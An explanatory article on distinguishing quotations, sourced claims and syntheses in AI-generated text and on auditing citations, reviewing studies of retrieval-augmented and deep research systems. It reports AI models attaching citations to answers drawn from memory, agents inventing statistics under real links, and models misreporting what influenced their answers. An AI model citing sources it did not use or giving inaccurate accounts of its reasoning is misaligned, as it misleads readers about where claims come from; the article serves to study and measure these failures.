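# Telling quotation, sourced claim and synthesis apart in AI-generated text, and checking its citations

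## What a quotation, a sourced claim and a synthesis each promise

Many AI systems now answer questions with citations, small markers that link a sentence to a web page, a paper or a file. The cited sentence may be a quotation, a sourced claim or a synthesis. A quotation presents the exact words of a source, usually in quotation marks. A sourced claim is a statement in the writer's own words that cites a source as support. A synthesis is a statement that the writer derived by combining, generalising or reasoning from sources, and that no single source makes. The marker looks the same in every case, so readers have to guess whether the model copied a fact, summarised scattered details or drew an inference. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of ordinary citation systems in *GenProve*.

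The usual way to produce such answers is retrieval-augmented generation: a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the language model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2026) note in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, that this doesn't produce citations on its own. Developers have to add a mechanism that links the answer to the documents. Some systems instead write the answer first and then search for pages that agree with it. A deep research agent searches many times before it writes a long cited report. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) model the agent with three actions (search the web, fetch a page, stop), which it uses to gather evidence for the report. Between these actions,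 the agent also produces its own plans and analyses. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) models the final report as the output of a running state that contains both these and the outside evidence. When OpenAI launched its agent, it advertised a report from hundreds of online sources in tens of minutes (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). Its user guide, *Deep research* (2025, last updated September 2026), still tells users to review the underlying sources themselves.

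### An invented example

The following case is invented, sources and all. Source A is the report of a trial with 120 nurses. After eight weeks, the nurses who used a sleep app "slept 22 minutes longer per night"; at six months there was no significant difference between the groups. Source B is a news story about that trial. Source C is a trial of the app with 900 people, and it found no effect. A user asks an AI system whether the app works, and the answer reads:

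> In a trial of 120 nurses, users of the app "slept 22 minutes longer per night" after eight weeks [A]. The gain had vanished by six months [A]. Two reports show that the app helps shift workers [A][B].

The words inside the quotation marks are a quotation, and they match A. The rest of that sentence, including the 120 nurses and the eight weeks, is a sourced claim that shares the quotation's marker. "The gain had vanished by six months" is entirely a sourced claim, because the model chose the wording and the marker points to A as support. "Two reports show that the app helps shift workers" is a synthesis, because the model put it together from A and B and neither source contains it. C does not appear in the answer.

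### Exact words, in fair context

A writer who uses quotation marks promises that the quoted words appear in the source. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a libel claim by the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson over a magazine article in which the journalist Janet Malcolm had put long passages in quotation marks as his own speech. In one passage, Masson compares himself to an "intellectual gigolo", a phrase that appears nowhere in more than 40 hours of tape. On the tape he says something milder, about being "much too junior within the hierarchy of analysis" for senior analysts to be seen with. The lower court had protected altered quotations as long as they were a rational interpretation of what the speaker had said. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning because readers take quotation marks to mean that the author is reporting what the speaker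 said rather than interpreting it.

The Court counted a deliberate alteration as knowing falsehood only if it materially changed the meaning, since a reporter who turns rambling speech into print has to punctuate and tidy it. An auditor of AI text can reasonably be stricter. Most of what a model quotes is already in writing, and copying text from a web page requires no such tidying, so a changed word doesn't have the innocent explanation the Court had in mind.

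A quotation promises that its words are exact and that the writer hasn't misled the reader by leaving something out. Masson also complained that Malcolm had left a crucial portion out of one passage, so that what remained misled the reader. Even when every quoted word is exact, a quotation can mislead if the writer has cut a condition, a negation, or the fact that the author was reporting somebody else's view.

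### No more than the source contains

A writer who makes a sourced claim promises that the content comes from the source, but not the exact words. The standard formulation comes from Rashkin and colleagues, who asked when a text is attributable to identified sources. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) sets out their two-step test. The checker first rewrites the statement so that it can stand alone, then asks whether it would be truthful to say "According to this source", followed by the statement. If so, the source supports it.

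A reader can't check "The gain had vanished by six months" against a document until it is rewritten as something like "the extra sleep of the nurses who used the app had vanished by six months". *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a system's answer about penguins has a citation after the single word "tallest". The reader has to work out the full claim, that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

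A sourced claim may contain less than its source, but it breaks its promise when it goes further, for example by covering a larger group of people, replacing "may" with "does", or turning a correlation into a cause. It also breaks its promise when the fact is real but appears in a different document from the one cited. Checkers should judge only whether the cited source supports the claim, without drawing on what they already know about the subject. Worledge and colleagues warn in the same 2023 paper that people and automated checkers still bring different background knowledge to the reading, so two careful checkers can disagree about the same sentence.

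Two common scores use this test. Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports at least part of the attached statement. Citation recall, which some papers call coverage, is the share of statements fully supported by their cited sources, counting only statements that need a citation. If a sentence states two facts and its only source supports just one of them, the citation counts as correct for precision, but the sentence counts as unsupported for recall.

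### The relations in symbols

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, express these promises as logical relations between a statement and the passages cited for it. Here $u$ is the statement, $Q$ is the set of cited passages and $q$ is any one of them, with each passage read in its original context. $Q \Rightarrow u$ means that $Q$ entails $u$, so anyone who accepts the passages must accept the statement. $Q \Leftrightarrow u$ means that each entails the other. The source for the last column of the table is a page containing the sentence "The Moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres."

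| Relation (their term) | In words | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (extractive) | The output is the passage itself | $u = q$, with one passage per statement | The Moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres. |
| Identity inside a sentence (quoted) | Marked, word-for-word passages with a few connecting words | $Q \Leftrightarrow u$, and every $q$ is a quoted substring of $u$ | The page reads: "The Moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres." |
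| Equivalence (paraphrased) | The same information in other words | $Q \Leftrightarrow u$ | The Moon is 3,475,000 metres across. |
| Entailment (entailed) | No more information than the passages, possibly less | $Q \Rightarrow u$ | The Moon is at least 3,000 kilometres across. |
| Added content (abstractive) | Some claims follow from the passages, others have no citation | $Q \Rightarrow u_{\text{cited}}$, with nothing required of the rest of $u$ | The Moon is 3,475 kilometres across and is the fifth-largest moon in the solar system. |

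Most sourced claims are meant to be entailed by their source. Equivalence is rarer than the word "paraphrase" suggests, because a strict paraphrase must keep everything in the source passage, and nearly every summary drops something. In a human evaluation by the same researchers, people took longer to verify sentences that were further from quotation, which are lower in the table.

Worledge and colleagues state in words that a quotation must not misrepresent its original context, a requirement that no substring relation can express. The arrow also makes entailment between ordinary sentences look more exact than it is. The 2023 paper calls it approximate reasoning, because the boundaries of meaning in natural language are fuzzy. For example, the notation doesn't help decide whether "no significant difference" entails "vanished".

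### A conclusion the sources justify but do not contain

Some syntheses fit $Q \Rightarrow u$ well. One test question in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* is whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, come from the same country. The quoted passages establish who directed each film, that Enrique Dawi was Argentine and that Reg Traviss is British. No passage contains the answer, which is no, but anyone who accepts them all must accept it. So $Q \Rightarrow u$ holds for the passages together but not for any one alone.

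Citation recall measures whether the cited sources jointly support a sentence, so the sentence can get a perfect score whether one page contains the statement or the model assembled it from several. To find out which, an auditor has to apply the "according to" test to each source separately.

The conclusion about shift workers is looser. It generalises from the people in a trial to a much larger group, and trial results can at best make that generalisation reasonable. The "according to" test doesn't work here, because "according to A and B, the app helps shift workers" would misreport A and B even if the generalisation were sound. The writer of a synthesis promises that the sources, read fairly and together, give good reason for the conclusion, and that the reader can see the step is the writer's own. Yu and colleagues list two ways research agents fall short of the first promise. In what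 they call synthesis hallucination, the evidence runs out and the agent fills the gap with what the model learned in training. In contradiction neglect, the sources disagree and the agent relies on whichever appeared early or prominently, without reconciling them.

The line between a sourced claim and a synthesis is partly a matter of judgement. In *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), eight graduate students traced sentences back to source sentences and labelled each link as quotation, compression (a paraphrase or summary), inference, or other (such as contradiction). The researchers measured agreement on a tenth of the examples using Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Depending on the language and the number of documents, kappa was 0.60 to 0.74 for finding the source sentences, but only 0.49 to 0.62 for naming the relation.

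Those labels do not correspond exactly to the three kinds used here. *TROVE* counts any verbatim or partial copy as quotation, with or without quotation marks. Here, a copy without quotation marks counts as a sourced claim, because it does not promise exact words. Compression can draw on several sources, and inference includes both a trivial step from one sentence and a broad generalisation from many. Zhu and colleagues also allow one sentence to carry several relations, as the sleep answer's opening sentence does.

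### Four questions about one citation

Whether a statement is true and whether its cited source supports it are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. Wallat and colleagues use the example "The capital of Germany is Berlin". Suppose the system has retrieved one document that states Berlin is the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. If the system cites the nightlife page, the statement is true but the citation is wrong. If a model accurately reports a falsehood from a page and cites that page, the statement is false but the citation is correct. The "according to" test checks only whether the source supports the statement. For a quotation, checking truth involves two questions, whether the source contains the words and whether what they assert is true.

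A cited page can support a statement even if the model didn't use the page to write it. If the system cites the page that names the capital, the model may have taken the answer from that page, or it may have known the answer from training and then attached a page that supported it. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalisation, and their experiment suggests that it is common. They define a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. "Causal faithfulness" is a safer name for this, since many papers use "faithfulness" to mean support. The output is the same whether or not the model used the page, so comparing the answer with the page can't show which happened. Testing this requires intervening in the process, for example by changing or removing the document and running the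 system again.

Worledge and colleagues made a related distinction in 2023 between sources that corroborate an output and training documents that contributed to it. If a different model had written the same sentence, the same sources would corroborate it, but the training documents that contributed to it might be entirely different.

The last thing to check is the quality of the source. The 2023 framework treats this separately from support, using a relevance score that lets a user rank sources that all support the statement, for instance by putting primary sources above derivative ones. Studies of citation quality often don't assess the sources themselves. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* assumes, within reason, that pages retrieved through Google are trustworthy and up to date, and leaves the harder assessment to future work. A system that cites only bad pages could therefore get a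 perfect score on such a benchmark.

The four questions about the sleep answer's six-month sentence call for different evidence. Reading A is enough to judge whether it supports the sentence. Running the system again without A would help show whether the model used it. The design of A's trial, including how many of the 120 nurses were still taking part at six months, helps show how good a source A is. A and C each provide some evidence about whether the app's effect really fades.

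## Why generated text mixes the three

The sleep answer carries no record of which words the model copied, which facts it restated and which conclusion it drew, because a language model writes all of them in the same way. It works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At step $t$ it computes

$$p(y_t \mid q, C, y_{<t}),$$

the probability of each possible next token $y_t$ given the question $q$, the retrieved passages $C$ and everything written so far, $y_{<t}$. The program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step. An opening quotation mark is one more token in $y_{<t}$. It makes copying from $C$ more likely, but it rules nothing out. After "slept 22 minutes" the model will probably write "longer", as in source A. If it writes "more" instead, the closing quotation mark follows just the same.

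### Quotation marks and citation markers are output

How often copying fails depends heavily on the model and the material. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) told three small open models to put evidence from the supplied passages in square brackets, then counted how many bracketed spans appeared word for word in those passages. On general-knowledge questions, 79% to 94% did. On medical questions that call for a free-form answer, 80% did for Llama-3.1-8B, 62% for Qwen3-4B and 37% for Mistral-Nemo. The models had the right passage in their input every time, so a failed search can't explain the mismatches.

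The count excludes spans with even one altered word, as well as invented ones, so Mistral-Nemo did not necessarily make up the other 63%. Larger models may well copy more accurately, but unless a developer adds a constraint or a check, they too are only choosing likely tokens.

A citation marker is also a short run of tokens. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied the point where Llama-3.1-8B either opens a citation with "[" or ends the sentence with a full stop. They ran each question twice, once with a one-sentence document that contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same structure. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which ones made the model more likely to cite. Citing depended heavily on early layers, where the model matched the name in the question with the same name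 in the document. When they amplified the components that promoted citing by a factor of 1.2, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had left out, and its answers stayed about as accurate as before.

So this model's citing can change while its answering stays the same. Van Dort and Heuss go further and suggest that citing may run in parallel to answering and rely on shallow cues such as matching names. The evidence for that is thinner, because they did not trace how the model arrives at its answers and so could not compare that process with the citing mechanism. In their main set-up, the document that names Uganda is also the one that answers the question, so it is hard to tell whether the model is matching names or recognising that the document is relevant.

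### Answering first and citing afterwards

If the marker depends on a match between sentence and document, a model can answer from what it learned in training and then cite a document that happens to agree. This is post-rationalisation: the document supports the statement but had no causal effect on it. From their definition of a faithful citation, Wallat and colleagues derive two consequences that an experimenter can test:

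- If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement, or else get it from another document or from memory.
- If someone adds irrelevant material to the input and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay where it was.

Their own experiment tests what happens when irrelevant material is present. It ran as follows.

1. Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to give cited answers, answered real user questions from five short Wikipedia passages.
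2. The researchers took a phrase to which the model had attached a citation, typically two to four tokens long ("Emperor penguin"), and appended it to a different passage.
3. They ran the model again with the doctored passage in its input.
4. They checked whether the model now cited the doctored passage for that phrase.

The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those answers, the model cited the doctored passage 12% of the time when the passage was chosen at random, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had judged it relevant but left it uncited. The paper's headline claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness comes from the last figure.

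The 57% comes from one model answering one set of questions under a condition designed to provoke the error, so it is not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The experiment also shows more about where the model places citation markers than about where its answers come from. Command R+ may have read the fact in the right passage and then cited the doctored one because its words matched the answer. Wallat and colleagues also note that the test assumes the inserted words don't change how the model reaches its answer, and that only examining its internal states could confirm this.

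Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control run without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. When the researchers appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode, the answer stayed the same but the citation moved to the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the input. Planting words in passages the model had retrieved but not cited moved the citation for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set drawn from other web text. The citation never moved in the control run.

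The control mattered more for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. The doctored passage still appeared among the citations in 79% to 90% of cases, but the same count without any planted words is 100%, because the researchers had picked those passages because the answer cited them. Counting only citations on the targeted sentence lowers the figure to between 11% and 20%. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that their results have a more innocent explanation. The planted words are in the doctored passage, so a model instructed to answer only from the passages might cite it because it is following that instruction. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

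### Editing the fact itself

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) look for a number, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the passages. They replace it throughout the passages with a false one and ask the question again. The model has used the passages if it gives the false number, and has relied on memory if it repeats the original. When the edited passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still wrote that it began in 1037, and cited two of those passages for that date.

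Across five Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from the model's memory by this test. Within the Qwen family, the rate mostly rose with size, from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, within a few percentage points of the rate for claims from the passages. A reader can therefore infer almost nothing about a claim's origin from the presence of a citation.

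These rates are far below 57% mainly because the two experiments count different things. Wallat and colleagues count markers that move to a passage with no real evidence in it, while Abbas and colleagues count answers that the model produced without the passages. The rates also depend heavily on how the passages are edited. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory for 4.6% of claims when the false date was two to five years from the true one, and for 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Rejecting a date that far off is arguably good behavior. In an early version of the test, the researchers forgot to edit the passages' titles, which sometimes gave the true date. That mistake alone raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B to 18.7%, compared with 8.2% in the corrected version.

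A model also doesn't always answer from memory when it can. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, yet it followed the edited passage for 191 of them. In ordinary use the passage and the model's memory usually agree, so an edit shows only what the model would have done if they had disagreed. When either would have been enough, the question of which one the model used may not have a single answer.

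Abbas and colleagues also report that small entailment models, which judge whether a passage supports a claim, did no better than chance at separating claims based on memory from claims based on the passages. They call the cause structural because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the support check passes. That argument holds almost by definition for ordinary, unedited passages, but their measurement is weak evidence for it. In the experiment, the cited passages give 1866 and the claim gives 1037. The entailment models missed this plain contradiction, which would lead a careful human checker to mark the claim as unsupported.

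Syntheses raise the same problem with more documents involved. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a case in which a model had to say whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood shared a nationality. The model correctly answered that they did, and the paper counts its citations as a perfect match with the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents, one at a time. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the set of citations. This is a single example, and removing a document can change the output for reasons unrelated to evidence. Still, citations that match the benchmark perfectly can differ greatly from the documents that influenced the output.

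### Asking the model where an answer came from

Asking a model whether its answer came from a document or from its own knowledge may not settle the question. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how four open models produce this report. After a model had answered, they deleted or swapped its stored internal state for the document, then asked where the answer had come from. The report never changed. They then took two runs with identical questions and answers but different documents, and copied the stored state of the question and answer from one into the other. Every report switched to match the run that had supplied the state.

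So these models use a trace left over from answering, which gives them more than rereading the document would. But the trace may indicate only that a supporting document was available, not that the model used it. The researchers also kept only runs in which the model's first report was the expected one, so the study can't show how often such reports are right.

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately eleven frontier models reported what influenced their answers. The test used answers suggested by the user rather than cited documents. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and rarely gave that answer without it. Nine of the models acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 did so in 71% and 55%, but they also credited the suggestion in 65% and 23% of the cases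 where it had made no difference. These results give reason to doubt models' self-reports, but the study did not measure citation behaviour, and models may report more accurately on documents they are told to cite.

### Notes made from notes

In a deep research agent, the model that writes the final report may never read most of the pages it cites. A typical system divides the work among several language models. A searcher condenses the pages that a search returns, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. At each step, the model can paraphrase a source's exact words, drop a link, or add a remark of its own that then appears to come from a source.

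Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured these losses in AI-Q (from Nvidia), MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open-source systems on a benchmark called DeepResearch Bench. They used 20 of its research tasks. Their main idea is to compare each sentence only with the input of the agent that wrote it, on the assumption that the input itself is sound. An LLM judge, a language model that decides whether one text supports another, then goes through the tests in a fixed order and stops at the first failure:

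1. Find the passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they do not fully support it, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. Discard the supporting passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
3. Look for citations on the sentence itself. If it has none, the error is *uncited output*.
4. Keep only the input passages whose citations all appear on the sentence. If these no longer support it, the error is *insufficient citations*.

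A sentence gets one label at most, so an invented sentence without a citation counts only as a hallucination.

Two examples from AI-Q show how one kind of statement turns into another. In the first, a researcher agent wrote a sentence of general analysis about neural networks in finance, with no citation. The orchestrator reworked the sentence and added a link to a journal article, so the model's synthesis reached the reader as a sourced claim. In the second, a researcher agent's note reproduced a first-person line from Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter ("We will keep most of our major holdings") and linked to the letter. The orchestrator turned the line into reported speech and dropped the link, so the reader got neither the exact words nor the source.

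Hirsch and colleagues sampled up to ten outputs per agent for each task. The table gives the share with a mistake.

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher: extracted snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher: summaries | 62.0% (several pages each) | 0.9% (one page each) | 14.9% (one page each) |
| Researcher: notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter: draft chapters | no such agent | 61.6% | no such agent |
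| Orchestrator: final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The sharpest contrast is within AI-Q, between the 3.8% for snippets and the 62.0% for summaries. A snippet is a span copied from one page. For the summaries, a commercial search service writes one answer from the top results for each query. Part of the gap comes from the tests, because a snippet only has to pass one check, whether its page fully supports it. A snippet can fail that check if it misleads because of what the extraction cut off, but it can't lose its citation, since it belongs to one known page.

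Summarising alone doesn't explain the rest of the gap. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages were wrong only 0.9% of the time, which suggests that errors start when a model merges several documents. The quality of the model also matters. TrajectoryKit summarises one page at a time too, but with a weaker model, and its summaries were wrong 14.9% of the time. The study did not vary the number of pages and the model separately, so it can't show how much each contributes to the errors.

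### Where the errors in the final report arise

Because many intermediate notes never reach the reader, Hirsch and colleagues also worked backward from sentences in the final report whose citations fail to support them. They checked the orchestrator first and, if it hadn't introduced the error, moved back to the agent that wrote the supporting passage. In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of these errors, a researcher 14.8% and the searcher 0.4%. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, mostly sentences with no citation. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator introduced 52.6% of the errors and the reporter introduced the rest. Some of MS-Agent's final citations pointed to the system's internal notes, which a reader can't open. In TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator introduced every error, and 95% of them were hallucinations, often a precise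 statistic attached to a page that doesn't contain it.

AI-Q's researchers get 70.8% of their sentences wrong but account for few of the errors in the report, partly because the orchestrator leaves out much of their work. The rule for assigning errors also lowers their share. The trace works backwards and stops at the first mistake it reaches, so an error by the orchestrator hides any earlier one. If a researcher drops a link and the orchestrator then uses the unlinked sentence, the error counts as the orchestrator's uncited input reliance. The 84.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to where the provenance was first lost, but it is a good guide to where a developer should intervene. Two small changes to the orchestrator's input and instructions each raised AI-Q's citation recall by about five percentage points.

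Errors that start early in the process are the hardest for a reader to notice. In one run of AI-Q, the search service summarised several pages about the US Space Force and added a commitment to share tracking data, though none of the pages mentioned such a commitment. A researcher agent repeated the claim and attached links to the pages. The orchestrator then restated it accurately and linked to three real articles, none of which supported it.

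To test the automated method, Hirsch and colleagues had two graduate students each label the same 50 sentences from AI-Q. The students' agreement before discussion was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, and a third person settled their disagreements. The method matched the final human label for 76% of the sentences (kappa 0.62). Because it differed on about one sentence in four, small differences between error types deserve little weight. The annotators' guidelines describe sentences from finished reports, so the 62.0% for search summaries appears to have no human check of its own. Nobody validated the labels for the other two systems.

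### Does training make it worse?

Training may add to the problem. One plausible explanation is that developers reward answers that read well and look complete. Quotation marks and citations make an answer look complete, so if the reward doesn't depend on where the words came from, the model learns to add them regardless of the source. Evidence supports parts of this explanation, but not its central claim about fluency.

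The best evidence concerns rewards for correct answers rather than for fluency. Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other groups had trained from it by reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. All four models answered from the same passages. Two of the agents, Search-R1 and ReSearch, moved their citations to doctored passages about as often as the original model. The third, R-Search, did so 3.0 percentage points more often on the web-text questions (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8), with no clear difference on the other sets. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points, but not one of two or three. It also prevented the agents from running their own searches, which they had been trained to do. Rewarding correct answers therefore brought no detectable improvement in citing, at least outside the agents' normal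 setting, but the results don't show that such rewards do harm.

Signé and colleagues' results bear more directly on fluency, though they did not train a model. They scored answers with ROUGE-L and BERTScore, standard measures of how closely an answer matches a reference answer in wording and meaning, respectively. On the medical questions where only 37% of Mistral-Nemo's bracketed spans were verbatim, its answers scored 0.431 on ROUGE-L and 0.730 on BERTScore. When the researchers forced the spans to match the source, 99% were verbatim, but the scores fell to 0.397 and 0.709. A developer choosing between the two versions on these scores would pick the one with unreliable quotations. Training a model to raise the scores might also make its quotations less reliable, but that is conjecture.

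Pressure to produce citations may also contribute. When Abbas and colleagues added four worked examples of cited answers to a prompt that had none, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's claims that came from memory rose from 5.4% to 12.6%. Their explanation is that the examples teach the format, so the model makes more citable claims and has more chances to get one wrong. Training on the same format may or may not have the same effect.

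What a model learns to disclose can also be very narrow. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to disclose in its reasoning when a user's suggestion had shaped its answer. The reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the answer shown to users stayed at chance (0.50). Training disclosure in the final statement directly raised its accuracy to 0.86. This fits the idea that models learn the specific behaviour that training targets and little else. A direct test of the fluency explanation would take two copies of one model, reward only one for polished, complete-looking answers, then plant phrases and edit facts in the passages given to both. None of these studies ran that comparison.

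## Choosing what to check: sampling, splitting and labelling the text

An audit of citations usually reports a percentage, such as the share of statements that their sources support. That percentage depends on which texts it describes, what counts as one statement, which statements a citation covers, and which statements the auditor checks. The auditor should write down the rules for these choices before opening any source, because after seeing the results it is easy to prefer whichever rule gives the expected answer.

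### One report or a whole system

For an auditor deciding whether to rely on one report, the population is the statements in that report, and checking all of them leaves no sampling error. If the auditor is instead judging the system that wrote the report, the population is everything the system would write in answer to some range of questions, and one report is a very small sample.

The definition has to include the system's settings. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 language models as research agents and had an LLM judge decide whether each cited page supported the facts in the sentence citing it. GPT-5.4 passed 79% of these checks when it could make only two tool calls, such as searches, but 17% when it could make 150.

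It must also account for answers that contain no citations. In the same study, Pixtral Large passed slightly more of the checks than GPT-5.4 (51.4% against 47.7%), but it produced valid citations for only 16.7% of the questions, while GPT-5.4 did so for all of them.

An auditor can also weight either each statement or each report equally. Suppose one report has 100 statements, 90 of them supported, and another has 10, 5 of them supported. Pooling the statements gives 95 out of 110, or 86%. Averaging the two reports' rates gives 70%. An auditor who takes the same number of statements from every report and pools the results is estimating the average over reports, even if they meant to estimate the rate over all statements.

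### The same question asked twice

A system can cite almost entirely different sources when someone repeats a question. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent one cybersecurity prompt to Google's deep research agent ten times. The median report cited 79 distinct web addresses. For each pair of reports, they calculated the share of all the addresses cited that appeared in both. The median share was just over 1%, which for two reports of 79 addresses means one or two in common. The overlap was higher, at 12%, for the organisations, products and other named things mentioned in the reports.

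That result comes from one system and one prompt, and the same article at a different address counts as a different source. A more lenient measure gives more overlap. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) repeated consumer questions on three AI search engines and compared only the websites they cited. The median overlap was about 0.3 for Gemini, 0.33 to 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity.

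An audit of one run therefore can't establish whether the citations in the next are sound, although the share of citations that are supported may vary less between runs than the sources cited. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen models answer 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. They ran the whole test three times. GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported 75.6%, 81.3% and 78.5% of its claims, and Claude Opus 5's supported 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%. Every model used the same stored search results, so an agent that searches the live web could vary more between runs.

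Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that an agent's score on coding tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they used. Differences that large can reverse a close comparison between two systems. Some of the variation remained even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always pick its most likely next token.

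### Splitting the text and dropping what needs no citation

Zhang and colleagues' procedure is a reasonable model for splitting an answer into statements:

1. Remove the formatting, so that headings and list numbers don't turn into sentences.
2. Take out the citation markers and record where each one stood. In their system a marker contains a quotation, and its full stops would create false sentence breaks.
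3. Split the remaining prose into sentences with a standard program.
4. Discard anything shorter than 15 characters.
5. Have a language model pick out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim.

The last step can greatly shrink the denominator. It kept 568 of GPT-5 mini's 574 sentences, but only 345 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 792. Zhang and colleagues explain that Claude Haiku often put quoted evidence into its answer, which left many sentences with little content of their own after step 2. An auditor who wants to check quotations could therefore lose the sentences that contain them.

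*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which trains a research agent partly by rewarding good citations, uses a language model to decide which uncited sentences need a citation. Under the model's instructions, a sentence needs one if it introduces a concrete fact, a result, a number, a comparison or an attribution. Introductions, transitions, restatements of the question and summaries that follow cited claims don't need one.

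The exemption for summaries is risky in an audit. After two cited sentences about the sleep trial, "So the app helps only in the short term" is a synthesis, though it looks like a summary, and it may well go further than the sources. An auditor should keep such sentences and note which earlier statements they rest on.

Excluding a sentence from the score is also different from counting it as a pass. The *DEEPRUBRIC* reward gives full marks to text that needs no citation and includes those marks in the average. With that method, an answer with five supported claims, five unsupported claims and ten transitions scores 75%, compared with 50% if the transitions are excluded.

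The size of the unit being checked also affects the score. Suppose an answer says that a trial followed 120 nurses for six months at three hospitals, and the source doesn't mention hospitals. The statement fails if it is scored as one sentence, but two of its three claims pass if they are scored separately. Whole-sentence scoring therefore penalises models that write long sentences. Among Claude Opus 5's claims with at least one accurate quotation, the quotations fully supported 59.3% of sentences under 25 words but only 28.1% of those with 35 words or more. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 81.0% and 72.1%. Length explains only part of the gap between the two models, since Claude Opus 5 scored lower at every length.

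Splitting the text into claims gives a fairer comparison, but it takes longer and can introduce errors. Each claim has to keep its conditions. An auditor who shortens "after eight weeks, the app added 22 minutes of sleep" to "the app added 22 minutes of sleep" will be checking a claim that isn't in the answer.

### Which statements a citation covers

Many sentences in a cited report have no citation of their own, so the reader has to guess whether the next citation applies to them. In their main analysis, Zhang and colleagues let a citation cover only the nearest preceding claim. Onweller and colleagues let a citation at the end of a passage cover all the uncited sentences before it in that passage, reasoning that language models often use one reference for several related claims.

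The following passage, invented like the sleep answer, cites the same source A:

> (1) The trial enrolled 120 nurses. (2) The researchers followed them for six months. (3) After eight weeks, users of the app slept 22 minutes longer per night [A]. (4) The maker of the app paid for the trial. (5) At six months there was no significant difference between the groups [A].

Suppose A supports every sentence except the fourth, because it doesn't mention who paid. All five state facts, so all five need a citation.

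| | Nearest claim only | All preceding uncited sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that a citation covers | 3 and 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Citation recall | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Support rate among covered sentences | 2 of 2 (100%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

The wider rule doubles citation recall and lowers the support rate among covered sentences. Citation precision is 100% under both rules, because each of the two markers supports at least part of what it covers. Sentence 4 is a defect either way, but it lacks a citation under the narrow rule and has the wrong one under the wider rule.

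On real answers, the effect depends on where a model puts its citations. Zhang and colleagues repeated their count, letting a citation reach back over up to five claims but not past the previous citation. The share of GPT-4.1 mini's claims with a citation rose from 49.6% to 86.3%, because this model tends to put its citations at the end of the answer. GPT-5 mini's share stayed at 100%.

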